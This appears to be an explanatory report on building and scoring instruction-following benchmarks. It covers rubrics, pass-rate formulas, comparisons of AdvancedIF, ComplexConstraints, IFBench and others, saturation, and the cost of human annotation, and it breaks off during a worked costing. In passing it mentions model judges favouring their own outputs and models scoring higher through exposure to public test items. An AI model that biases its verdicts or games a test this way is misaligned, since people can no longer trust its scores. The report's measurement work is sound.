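# Human-written and model-generated test data for instruction following in language models

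## The parts of an instruction-following test and who can supply them

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a user asks in a prompt, the written request that the model responds to. A language model is a program that has learned to write text by training on large amounts of it. The user usually sets a task and some limits on the response, such as what to include or leave out, how long it may be, and what tone it should take. A model that writes an excellent 300-word summary has still failed to follow instructions if the user asked for 100 words.

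Developers measure instruction following with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts together with a method for scoring the responses. A person can write this material (human-written data), a model can write it (model-generated data), or a person can check and correct a model's draft (human-checked data). Models work faster and cost less than people, but using them has drawbacks that depend on which part of the test they supply.

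### One prompt and its criteria

Suppose the manager of a leisure centre types this into a chat assistant:

> Write an email to our members. The pool is closing from 3 to 14 March so we can replace the heating, but the gym and sauna stay open and they should know that. Put the dates in the subject line, keep the email under 120 words, no exclamation marks please. Apologetic, but don't grovel.

Someone who wants to mark the response might draw up this list:

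| | Criterion | Stated in the prompt? | Can a short program check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The subject line gives the closing dates, 3 to 14 March | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | The email has fewer than 120 words | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | The email contains no exclamation marks | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | The email tells members that the gym and sauna stay open | Yes | No |
| 5 | The email apologises without grovelling | Yes | No |
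| 6 | The email promises nothing the manager did not mention, such as a refund | No | No |

Each row is a criterion, meaning one yes-or-no requirement that a response must meet, and the six together form the rubric for this prompt.

A program can check criteria 1 to 3, as it can the instructions in IFEval, the widely cited benchmark from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The program still has to be written carefully, since a search for the exact words "3 March" would wrongly fail the subject line "Pool closed 3–14 March". Criterion 4 needs a person or a model to read the email, because a search for "gym" and "sauna" would also pass an email announcing that both are shut.

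Criterion 6 is implicit. The manager never ruled out refunds, because it did not occur to her that an assistant might offer them. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, label every criterion in their benchmark as explicit or implicit, and as objective or subjective. (They work for Surge AI, which sells human-written data, so they have a commercial interest in criteria that require human insight.) In one of their examples, a user summarises an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A criterion based on a literal reading of the request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. To avoid this, their writers read several model responses and restate what the user wants, and why, before they draft any criteria.

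### What "advanced" adds

The pool email is a single request with a handful of limits. *AdvancedIF*, a benchmark from Meta (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses "advanced" for more demanding situations. A prompt may contain six or more instructions, some of which apply only under a condition ("if you mention the café, give its hours"). An instruction may also carry over from an earlier turn of the conversation or come from a system prompt. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) defines the system prompt as the standing layer of instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's first message. The system prompt specifies such things as the assistant's tools, its output format and when it should refuse.

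Conversations are hard to test because users refine, change and even contradict their earlier requests, as *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, points out. Say the manager reads the draft and replies, "Good, now make it friendlier and mention the café." The ban on exclamation marks still holds, even though the new message does not repeat it and a friendlier tone tends to invite them. If she later says that one exclamation mark at the end is fine, criterion 3 is out of date, and a marker who still applies it will wrongly fail a response that ends with one.

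A system prompt adds a second author, whose instructions may conflict with the user's. Suppose the company that supplies the assistant has put "never offer refunds" in the system prompt, and the manager asks for an email that offers one. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about OpenAI's rules for its models, describes a scheme that assigns each instruction a level of authority and has the model prioritise the letter and spirit of the higher one. Under that scheme, the supplier's rule would normally take priority. A rubric that required the refund offer would then penalise the right response, so whoever writes the criteria has to resolve the conflict first.

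### Three jobs

Turning the manager's request into a test item involves three separate jobs: writing the prompt, writing the criteria, and giving the verdicts.

The prompt could come from a real manager, a paid writer imagining one, or a language model told to write a plausible office request. An ordinary program can also assemble prompts from a stock of parts. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) had a program draw combinations from 36 types of instruction that code can check, discard the combinations that no response could satisfy, and fill in the numbers.

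A person or a model can also write the criteria. Criteria 1 to 5 nearly restate the request, so either should be able to write them. Criterion 6 requires some thought about the manager's position, so the choice of author probably matters most there.

A verdict can come from a program, a person or a judge, which is a language model that decides whether a response meets a criterion. A program can settle criteria 1 to 3, while a person or a judge can mark all six. In AdvancedIF, the judge receives the conversation, the response and the rubric, and returns a yes or no for each criterion and another for the whole. Judges can also rate a response's overall quality or pick the better of two responses, and *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) lists these uses alongside rubrics and programmatic checks. *RubricEval* (2026) calls marking against a rubric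 "a prevailing paradigm" for instruction following.

In practice, these jobs overlap. Mehta and colleagues test each criterion on a model judge before they use it. The writer marks a sample response by hand and checks whether the judge agrees, then edits the response to reverse the correct verdict and checks whether the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged the phrase "his heart". The writers reworded the criterion to specify what poets mean by alliteration, so a model influenced the wording of a human-written rubric.

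The label "human-annotated" is therefore ambiguous. A test's prompts can come from two sources, its criteria from two and its verdicts from three, which makes twelve kinds of test, and people do all the work in only one of them. He and colleagues call AdvancedIF human-annotated. Human experts did write its prompts and criteria, but o3-mini, an OpenAI model, gives the verdicts. For the multi-turn prompts, the experts first held a conversation with a model, so the model wrote part of the text before the final request. They also kept only the prompts on which a model's final response went wrong, so a model's weaknesses shaped the selection. These choices are defensible, but another team could apply the same label to model-generated prompts that people had only marked, and the two tests would have very little in common.

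The distinction matters because each job can go wrong in a different way. A model-generated prompt may be tidier than one a busy manager would type. If the rubric lacks criterion 6, an email that promises refunds gets full marks. A careless marker can miss that an email is grovelling, and a model judge may rate its own outputs too highly, a bias known as self-preference.

### Two ways of adding up the verdicts

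There are two common ways to combine six verdicts on an email into a score. The criterion pass rate is the share of criteria that the responses meet. The all-or-nothing score is the share of prompts on which the response meets every criterion. An email whose only fault is one exclamation mark meets five of the six criteria, so its criterion pass rate is 83% and its all-or-nothing score is zero.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, give the formulas. Take m prompts with n criteria each, and let sᵢⱼ equal 1 if the response to prompt i meets criterion j, and 0 if it does not. Then:

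Criterion pass rate = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

All-or-nothing score = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

The product Πⱼ is 1 only when every factor is 1, so one failure makes the whole prompt fail. Harada and colleagues call the two scores instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, Vasileva calls them marginal and strict satisfaction rates, and Mehta and colleagues call them the mean criterion pass rate and the task pass rate.

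When rubrics differ in length, the criterion pass rate is ambiguous, so two papers can report different rates from identical verdicts. For example, one prompt might have 2 criteria, both met, and another might have 18, of which 9 are met. Pooling all the criteria gives 11 out of 20, or 55%, while averaging the two prompts' rates gives 75%.

Two models can also have the same pass rate but very different all-or-nothing scores. For example, two models might each answer six prompts like the manager's, with six criteria per prompt. One model misses a single criterion in every response. The other meets all the criteria in five responses and none in the remaining one. Both meet 30 of 36 criteria, a pass rate of 83%, but the first model's all-or-nothing score is 0% and the second's is 83%.

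Long rubrics widen the gap. If a model meets each criterion with probability p, independently of the others, it meets all n with probability pⁿ. A model that meets 97% of criteria would therefore fully pass 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of prompts with 20 criteria. This length is realistic, since the rubrics of Mehta and colleagues have 10 to 40 criteria.

| Criterion pass rate | Fully passed, 6 criteria | Fully passed, 20 criteria | Fully passed, 40 criteria |
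|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 12% | 1% |
| 95% | 74% | 36% | 13% |
| 97% | 83% | 54% | 30% |
| 99% | 94% | 82% | 67% |

The independence assumption cannot hold exactly. As Vasileva notes, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every criterion that depends on the sentence count. When failures fall on the same prompts like this, fewer prompts fail overall and the all-or-nothing score rises above pⁿ. With 20 criteria at 97% each, the model fully passes 97% of prompts if all 20 criteria always succeed or fail together. If no two failures fall on the same prompt, 20 × 3% = 60% of prompts fail and 40% pass. The 54% calculated by assuming independence lies between these limits, much closer to the lower one.

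Errors in the verdicts compound in the same way. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that responses meet, and its errors are independent, a flawless response to a 20-criterion prompt will pass all-or-nothing scoring only 54% of the time. Vasileva still prefers this strict score, arguing that a deployed system has to satisfy all its requirements at once. The criterion pass rate distinguishes a response that meets 28 of 30 criteria from one that meets 15, whereas the all-or-nothing score gives both zero. But the pass rate depends on how finely the writer divides the rubric. Splitting criterion 1 into "gives the start date" and "gives the end date" changes the pass rate of an email that omits both from 5/6 to 5/7, but leaves its all-or-nothing score at zero.

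### What makes test data good

Neither score is very useful if it is based on poor prompts and criteria. Test data can be good in some respects but not others.

A test must first be valid. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. This includes content validity, which is whether the test covers all the important aspects of the ability, and ecological validity, which is whether it bears on real-world settings. A test made up only of criteria like 1 to 3 would have weak content validity, since an email with the right dates in the subject line and the word "heating" forty times in the body would meet all three. Mehta and colleagues object to code-checked tests because a page of nonsense can pass them.

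A prompt can be difficult without revealing anything about the model. If the manager's prompt had set a limit of ten words, nearly every response would fail, because an email that short can't include the news, the apology and the exceptions. A mistaken criterion or an unreasonable marker also makes a test harder without making it more informative.

A difficult test may also fail to separate models, which requires their scores to spread out. A test is saturated when the best models all score near the top, and one on which they all score near zero is no more informative. *Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a test separates models by dividing the standard deviation of their scores by the mean score, then multiplying by the square root of the share of model pairs that lie more than two percentage points apart.

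A test may separate models clearly and still put them in the wrong order. A judge that favors long responses, for example, could spread the models out by wordiness. Qian and colleagues therefore assess ranking as a separate quality by comparing a benchmark's order of models with the orders that similar benchmarks produce. They use Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite orders, with 0 meaning no relation. Tau is the share of model pairs that two tests order alike minus the share they order differently. Four models make six pairs, so if the tests disagree on one pair, tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67.

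A high rank correlation between two tests shows that they agree, but they may agree because they share a flaw. Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low, so a test that marks every model 20 points too low still ranks them perfectly.

The remaining quality is how faithfully the test reflects what users want, and the leisure-centre manager is the authority on that. Suppose one test includes criterion 6 and another leaves it out. If all the models are about equally prone to promising refunds, the two tests will rank them in much the same order, with a rank correlation close to 1, but the manager would learn about the refunds only from the first test.

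## What existing benchmarks contain and how fast they wear out

He and colleagues built AdvancedIF partly because they found human-written tests scarce. They argue that most existing benchmarks have prompts or rubrics generated by a language model, and that such material is "usually of lower quality". Readers can check the scarcity by counting the human-written benchmarks in the paper's table of earlier work. The claim about quality is harder to check because the table records who wrote each test but not how well it works.

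### Who wrote the prompts and the criteria

Three of the eight earlier benchmarks in the comparison contain only instructions that code can check, so they need no rubrics. These are IFEval, IFBench (from the research institute Ai2) and IFScale, which tests how many instructions a model can follow at once. The other five, FollowBench, InFoBench, WildIFEval, ComplexBench and MultiChallenge, have rubrics.

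The table below adds five more sets. Its first nine rows use He and colleagues' labels. Their label "synthetic" covers both text that a model composed and text that a program assembled. CFBench, StructFlowBench and SysBench are among the sources of *RubricEval*, which lists their criteria as "human-crafted/verified". This could mean that people wrote the criteria or that they approved a model's drafts. *RubricEval* does not label the prompts.

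| Benchmark | Prompts | Criteria | Covers | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Synthetic | Code checks | Single requests | 541 |
| IFBench | Human | Code checks | Several turns | 300 |
| IFScale | Synthetic | Code checks | Single requests | 500 |
| FollowBench | Mixed | Synthetic | Single requests | 1,852 |
| InFoBench | Human | Human | Single requests | 500 |
| WildIFEval | Human | Synthetic | Single requests | about 12,000 |
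| ComplexBench | Human | Human | Single requests | about 1,150 |
| MultiChallenge | Mixed | Human | Several turns | 273 |
| AdvancedIF | Human | Human | Several turns, system prompts | 1,645 |
| CFBench | No label | Human or human-checked | Single requests | 1,000 |
| StructFlowBench | No label | Human or human-checked | Several turns | 643 |
| SysBench | No label | Human or human-checked | Several turns, system prompts | 2,500 |
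| ComplexConstraints | Human | Human | Single requests | 75 |
| Scale AI's private set | Human | Human | Single requests | 1,054 |

The claim that human-written test data is scarce holds, but only narrowly. Five of the eight earlier benchmarks contain synthetic prompts or criteria. Among those with rubrics, InFoBench and ComplexBench are entirely human-written, but neither covers conversations or system prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ComplexBench*, a page of model responses to that benchmark, describes its instructions as Chinese. That leaves InFoBench as the only fully human-written English benchmark with rubrics, and it contains 500 single requests with an average of 4.5 criteria each.

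StructFlowBench and SysBench came out before AdvancedIF and together cover conversations and system prompts, but He and colleagues leave them out of the comparison. AdvancedIF's claim to novelty stands if people only approved a model's drafts of the criteria in these two benchmarks, but it is weaker than the paper's table suggests if people wrote them from scratch. Either way, StructFlowBench has only 2.8 criteria per prompt and SysBench 2.4, compared with 7.6 in AdvancedIF. Human-written tests were therefore already available for simple requests but scarce for advanced instruction following.

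### How people built AdvancedIF

Of AdvancedIF's 1,645 dialogues, 402 are single requests, 736 are conversations in which earlier instructions still apply in later turns, and 507 test system prompts. The conversations with carried-over instructions average 7.7 turns. The system-prompt dialogues are the longest, averaging 11.2 turns, and have almost ten criteria each.

Each prompt targets one kind of difficulty, such as revising a document through several versions or staying consistent with earlier replies when the user pushes back. In one published example, the user asks for 10 to 15 family-friendly songs, then rules out the Beatles, then asks for different suggestions. Three of the four criteria in the rubric for the third response come from the earlier messages.

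The person who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric of up to 20 criteria, which other people reviewed over several rounds. He et al. had one person write both so that the rubric would match what the prompt was meant to ask. But because writers already know what they meant, they may not notice when they have left it out of the prompt, so the reviewers have to catch the omission.

He and colleagues also avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions and prompts that mostly test something else, such as factual knowledge. In *AdvancedIF and Our Philosophy on Building Benchmarks*, however, Surge AI, the data company that helped Meta build the benchmark, describes real users as ambiguous and confusing and says it sought out "weird" queries that models could not understand. Both accounts may be accurate, since a prompt can be odd without being ambiguous. Still, a benchmark without ambiguous requests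 leaves out part of what makes real requests hard.

The team kept only the prompts that a model had failed, which makes the test harder but also skews comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each fail 300 of 1,000 draft prompts, so they are equally good. The team keeps only the 300 that A failed, so A's original responses score zero. If B's failures are independent of A's, B will fail about 90 of the 300 and score 70%. If B is closely related to A and shares 200 of its failures, B will score 33%. A would probably score above zero on a second attempt, because a model's responses vary, but it would still be at a disadvantage.

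He and colleagues do not name the model they used to select prompts, so readers cannot tell which developer's models it handicaps. The same problem affects HealthBench Professional, a medical test from OpenAI. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* warns that the test's makers chose examples that were hard for OpenAI's own models, which partly confounds comparisons with other companies' models. (Mercor runs public leaderboards and sells expert-written data.)

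He et al. concede that prompts chosen this way may not represent the full range of real use. They also wrote rubrics only for the final turn of each conversation, so a model that commits to an answer too early or makes a bad edit halfway through loses points only if the mistake affects its last response.

### How people built ComplexConstraints

ComplexConstraints has only 75 public prompts, but they come with 1,559 criteria, or about 21 each. All are single requests modelled on professional work. In one example from Surge AI, which built the benchmark, a team of six has to furnish a new office for £3,000. Everyone except the boss has a £500 cap, one employee needs a medical accommodation, standing desks take priority, and desk plants don't count towards anyone's individual budget. The model has to present its plan as a draft email to the boss, with prices and totals, which is graded on 30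 criteria. The instructions affect one another, since an expensive chair for one person leaves less money for the rest.

Mehta and colleagues describe three stages:

1. A domain expert drafts the prompt, along with a reference response.
2. An expert writes the rubric, using the reference response as an anchor.
3. A second expert reviews the work independently, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreement.

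The reference response gives the rubric's writer something concrete to work from, but it may also tie the criteria to one way of solving the task. Surge AI itself warns against this in its essay on AdvancedIF, because open-ended work rarely has a single correct answer. The second expert reduces this risk somewhat, since a fresh reader is more likely to think of a different solution that the rubric would wrongly fail.

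Mehta and colleagues also advise splitting criteria only as far as each one is still meaningful, because finer criteria can give partial credit to a response that is confidently wrong. In the pool email, a subject line saying that the pool closes on 14 March would meet separate criteria for "mentions March" and "mentions the 14th", even though 14 March is the day the closure ends.

The paper's account of the benchmark's difficulty is less convincing. It says the difficulty "is not artificially engineered" and comes from the realism of the prompts, but it also says that the task writers tried frontier models on the tasks and adjusted the difficulty of each one. Low scores at launch therefore partly reflect how hard the writers chose to make the test.

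Seventy-five prompts is also a small sample. A score of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way from the choice of prompts alone. The equivalent margin for AdvancedIF is about 2 points at a score of 78%. In June 2026 the top seven models on ComplexConstraints were within 7 points of one another. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these margins because all the models answer the same prompts, but the order of the top models was still uncertain.

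### MultiChallenge's mixed approach

MultiChallenge, from the data company Scale AI, uses 273 conversations to test four skills: retaining instructions, recalling details from earlier turns, staying self-consistent and editing successive versions of a text. He et al. class its prompts as part human and part synthetic, and its criteria as human-written. Surge AI, which was promoting a competing benchmark at the time, dismissed the conversations as artificial.

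The human-written part has needed repairs. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta and Siegel (2026) revised about 54 tasks, a fifth of the benchmark, to remove ambiguity. According to Scale AI, part of this work was tightening the yes-or-no questions used for marking, which were not all clear even though people had written them. Scale AI fixed some of these criteria more than a year after publication, whereas Mehta and colleagues try to find such problems before release by testing each criterion on a judge.

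Gupta and Siegel also switched to a new judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because both the tasks and the judge changed, scores from before and after March 2026 are not strictly comparable. Scores had already risen quickly before the change. According to LLM Stats' *Scale MultiChallenge*, a page that collects published results, every frontier model scored below 50% when the benchmark came out, and OpenAI's GPT-5 later reached 69.6%.

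### How fast the scores rose

IFEval is an example of a worn-out test. In He and colleagues' experiments, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% on IFEval, but only 51.4% on AdvancedIF and 37.4% on MultiChallenge. After they trained the model to satisfy rubrics, its score rose by 6.7 points on AdvancedIF and 2.9 on MultiChallenge, but by just 0.1 on IFEval. A developer who looked only at IFEval would have concluded that the training did nothing. A large gain on AdvancedIF is expected because the training resembled it, and each figure comes from a single run.

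AdvancedIF is wearing out too. When it appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 had the best average score, 77.9% in the paper's results table. The paper's text rounds the best results down to "around 70%" in one place and "around 75%" in another. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of leaderboards from 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with 86.7%. LLM Stats lists 85.0% for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, a score Microsoft itself reported in June 2026.

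The rise from 77.9% to 86.7% may partly reflect differences in how the two scores were measured. He and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, while Mercor uses Gemini 3.5 Flash and runs each prompt four times. Mercor may also average the scores differently. He and colleagues take the mean of their three category scores, which gives the smallest category as much weight as the largest. Pooling all 1,645 dialogues instead would put GPT-5's original score at 76.7%. These differences probably don't explain the whole rise, but a gap of a point or two between the two sets of results means little.

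The narrow gap between the leading models matters more for saturation. The top five models on Mercor's leaderboard score between 84.0% and 86.7%, and only two of the ten possible pairs are more than two points apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro also beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 2.5 points, despite being months older. On the finance tasks in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Gemini scores 0.3% and Claude 36.5%. Finance work draws on other abilities, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, AdvancedIF may be close to its ceiling, since a large advance in general ability didn't lead to a higher score on it. Mistakes in the rubrics or the verdicts could keep even a perfect model below 100%, and a Google judge might be lenient towards Google's models.

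AdvancedIF no longer ranks the best models, but it can still separate weaker ones, so it can be useful to someone building a small model. Mehta and colleagues measured a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters at 28.2%, far below Llama 4 Maverick.

Scores have risen fastest on ComplexConstraints. On 3 June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led, fully passing 40.4% of prompts, and five of the 18 models scored below 5%. By late 2026, Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 73.7% on Surge AI's leaderboard, and five other models scored above 70%. The newer page does not restate the scoring rule, so this comparison assumes that a response must still meet every criterion.

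All-or-nothing scoring helps explain a jump of this size. If criteria are independent and a typical prompt has 19 of them, a score of 40.4% corresponds to meeting 95.3% of individual criteria, and a score of 73.7% corresponds to 98.4%. An improvement of three points per criterion would then raise the headline score by 33 points. All-or-nothing scoring also made the benchmark look very hard at launch, when the best models may already have been meeting about 19 criteria in 20.

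Developers can also train for a benchmark of this type. Mehta and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on about 900 further prompts from the same production process, and its criterion pass rate on unseen prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. That nearly matched a Qwen model about 60 times larger that had not had this extra training. It is not publicly known whether the leading developers used similar data, so the rise in scores since June could reflect generally better models, targeted training, or both.

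IFBench has lasted better, even though a program checks all its instructions. It has 58 types of instruction, including awkward ones such as putting a keyword in an exact position. Ai2 (2026) took the underlying prompts from real user conversations. The best score was 82.9% in May 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, now lists xAI's Grok 4.3 first on its *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard, with 83.3%. The newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not in the top three, possibly because they score lower or because Artificial Analysis has not tested them.

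Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that most tests in his company's main index saturate within about six months. He gave two reasons why IFBench had not. Developers put more effort into training for coding and tool use, and progress there rarely improves precise instruction following. IFBench's wide range of instructions also makes it harder to train for directly. Ai2 made IFBench and so has an interest in this account, but it fits what happened to IFEval, which has only 25 types of instruction. Mehta and colleagues cite the IFBench paper's finding that models tuned to such a small set do poorly on types they have not seen.

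IFBench and ComplexConstraints also disagree about which models follow instructions well. Five models appear in both Ai2's May figures and the June leaderboard for ComplexConstraints:

| Model | IFBench, May 2026 | ComplexConstraints, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54–59% | 33.6% |

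The two tests rank six of the ten pairs of models in the same order, so Kendall's tau is only 0.2. Five models are too few for a firm estimate, and the testers may have used different versions or settings, particularly for Grok. Still, both tests are meant to measure instruction following, and a buyer choosing between Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.7 would pick a different model depending on which test they used.

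### Tests that stay private

A public test can leak into training data, or developers can practise on it, so some companies keep their prompts secret. Scale AI's *Instruction Following* describes a private set that is rare because people wrote, reviewed and audited the prompts. More than 40 writers, who were barred from using language models or public resources, produced over 2,500 prompts. Reviewers cut these to about 1,500, and a final audit left 1,054.

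People also judged the responses, marking each one on 12 yes-or-no criteria and then comparing it with another model's response on a seven-point scale. Each pair of models was compared at least 50 times, with three people judging each comparison. The leaderboard's 19 models form 171 pairs, so this took at least 25,650 marking sessions, not counting two layers of review and an audit of a tenth of the work.

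The test still wore out despite all this effort. Scale AI retired it in January 2025, when OpenAI's o1 led with 92.0% and the lowest of the 19 models scored 79.4%. Keeping the prompts secret can prevent models from scoring higher just because they have seen them before, but scores still rise as models improve.

Keeping prompts secret is also difficult once testing begins, because the prompts usually have to pass through the developer's servers. Scale AI therefore lists a model only if its developer has not encountered the prompts before. This rule protects the scores but makes it hard to track one developer's progress across several models.

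There is little direct evidence on whether private tests last longer than public ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines this question in a study of saturation in 60 benchmarks, but only four of them are private, too few to show anything but a very large difference.

Another way to check is to test models on newly written tasks, as Mercor has done for several public benchmarks. None of these benchmarks tests instruction following, but the results for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, show a possible sign of wear. Claude Fable 5 solved 95.9% of the 500 public tasks and 78.7% of Mercor's 50 new ones, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 82.9% and 82.7%. If the new tasks were just harder, both models should have done worse on them. One possible explanation is that exposure or practice had made the public tasks easier for some models. However, with only 50 new tasks, each score on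 them has a margin of error of more than 10 points, and Mercor has a commercial reason to show that new expert-written tasks are needed.

### What authorship explains

These benchmarks do not show that human-written tests last longer or rank models better. People wrote all the prompts and criteria in AdvancedIF, and the top models' scores have bunched together within about a year. Scale AI's private set was also made entirely by people, and it also saturated. IFBench has no human-written rubrics and has held up comparatively well. These cases do not show that authorship is irrelevant either, because the tests also differ in age, language, rubric length, scoring rule and choice of judge, and any of these differences could hide an effect of authorship.

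Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in human-written data, declared AdvancedIF's instructions largely mastered when it launched ComplexConstraints. Mehta and colleagues call AdvancedIF "independently developed", although their employer helped to build it. Its independence matters because they use it to show that their training data teaches a general skill. After training on ComplexConstraints data, the small Qwen model's score on AdvancedIF rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. They note that different people wrote the two sets of rubrics. But the same company helped to create both, so part of the gain could come from a shared idea of what a good prompt and rubric look like.

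Surge AI argues, reasonably, for human writers on the grounds that a model asked to write test questions will tend to produce the kind it already handles well and leave out the oddities of real requests. The company offers no experiment to support this. To test it, researchers would need to have people and a model write prompts to the same brief, then give both sets to the same models and mark the answers the same way.

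## What human-written test data costs

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) found that having a model generate reading-comprehension questions was "orders of magnitude cheaper" than paying crowd workers to write them, but that checking the generated questions was still expensive.

They paid 16 researchers $16 an hour, or $256 in all, to compare the model's work with human work. They then recruited 59 people online to answer the generated questions, because a question that careful readers answer differently is probably ambiguous. The 1,242 answers cost $1,744, about $1.40 each. Each question needed three answers, so checking it cost about $4.20. These sums exclude the authors' own time. While refining their instructions to the model, they read and judged 1,347 generated questions and edits, which would take about 45 hours at two minutes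 each.

### Crowd pay and expert pay

Most careful readers can do crowd work, and it pays little. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Mercor closed a project that paid $21 an hour and offered the workers another at $16. Expert work uses professional knowledge. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reports that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers writing prompts and building financial models.

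The table lists these rates alongside others from Fortune (2026) and Mercor's job advertisement *Data Annotator* (2026). It also includes rates from *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) and *The AI Training Rate Card*, both by AITraining.jobs, a job board that tracks the industry.

| Work | Pay per hour | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General annotation for Mercor | $16 | November 2025 | Ngo |
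| Auditing other annotators' work for Mercor | $40–45 | April 2026 | Mercor |
| All advertised roles, median | $50 | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Mercor's experts, average claimed by the company | $86 | January 2026 | Fortune |
| Bankers writing prompts for OpenAI | $150 | October 2025 | El Chmouri |
| Medicine and nursing at Handshake AI, median advertised | $180 | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
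| Law, medicine and finance at Surge AI, median advertised | $300 | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |

Advertised pay rates are a rough guide to cost. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, Surge AI's median rate is 12.5 times the $24 median at Volga Partners, the lowest-paying platform. Platforms probably use the same job category for very different tasks.

The buyer also pays more than the worker receives. Sacra, an investor-research firm, estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's revenue. On that basis, an expert who earns $86 an hour costs the buyer $123 to $143 an hour.

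Checking test data usually costs less than writing it, mostly because it is quicker. For *BanTMedQA* (2026), a medical test in Bangla, physicians earned 20 taka for each reference answer they wrote, which took two or three minutes, and 5 taka for each rating, which took about one. Longer material takes far longer to check. Physicians working on *ProMedical* (2026) needed about 30 minutes to assess one instruction with two responses and a detailed rubric.

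### What whole sets have cost

The fullest accounts come from medical tests. These don't measure instruction following, but many of them use rubrics, so the work is similar.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, cost roughly 1.6 million yuan for 2,500 cases, or 640 yuan each (about $90 at seven yuan to the dollar). For that sum, 141 physicians wrote, reviewed and revised the cases and rubrics. In one part of the project, the team discarded any case that still had problems after three rounds of review.

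*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of OpenAI's HealthBench, cost about 11,000 yen per case (a little over $70 at 150 yen to the dollar) for 80 cases. The plan allowed 30 minutes to create each case and another 30 to review it, split evenly between two reviewers.

The cost of a finished rubric also includes the work spent on rejected ones. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) logged 919 hours of clinicians' work on rubrics for medical notes. They report 17.7 minutes and $29.50 per accepted rubric, which implies pay of $100 an hour, compared with $0.02 for a model-generated rubric. But of the 5,797 rubrics the clinicians created, 3,060 passed validation and 1,646 went into the final set. Dividing the 919 hours by the number of rubrics in the final set gives 34 minutes, or $56, per rubric. These rubrics are also short, with a median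 of five criteria, and the clinicians could start from a pre-filled draft.

Shah and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what HealthBench's criteria cost to write. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, 262 physicians wrote the benchmark's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical dialogues. At 17.7 minutes for every five criteria, the writing would take nearly 2,900 hours, or about $290,000 in pay at $100 an hour.

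### What a verdict costs

Marking responses is a separate cost that recurs with every new model. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) directly compared three ways of marking five models' responses to 50 instruction-following prompts. If the sampled prompts had rubrics of average length, each method required about 1,130 verdicts.

| Marker | Total cost | Cost per verdict | Time | Accuracy |
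|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts, majority vote | $1,416 | $1.25 | 24 hours | Reference |
| Three crowd workers, majority vote | $187.50 | $0.17 | 36 hours | 84% |
| GPT-4 | $19.40 | $0.02 | 1 hour | 89% |

Qin and colleagues scored the other markers against the experts' majority verdict, so the experts' accuracy is the reference. They priced the experts at $59 an hour, based on salary data. The crowd workers cost nearly ten times as much as GPT-4, took longer and agreed with the experts less often.

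Judges have since become much cheaper. For *JHealthBench-L*, 30,780 verdicts from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $28.70 at list prices, including a 50% discount for work that can wait. That is less than a tenth of a cent per verdict, about one-eighteenth of what GPT-4 cost Qin and colleagues. A more capable judge would cost more, and so would long conversations, because the judge has to process all the earlier turns. For AdvancedIF, He and colleagues describe their choice of o3-mini as a compromise between accuracy and cost.

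### A worked costing

Suppose a buyer wants 1,000 prompts with 10 criteria each. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- An expert takes an hour to write a prompt and its rubric, including any corrections. At the pace of Shah and colleagues' clinicians, ten criteria would take 35 minutes, which leaves 25 for the prompt.
- Two other experts review each item for 15 minutes, as in *JHealthBench-L*.
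- Everyone earns $100 an hour, and the supplier passes on two-thirds of what the buyer pays, so an hour costs the buyer $150.
- A model drafts a prompt and its rubric for $0.10. This is generous, given the $0.02 that Shah and colleagues report for a rubric about half as long.
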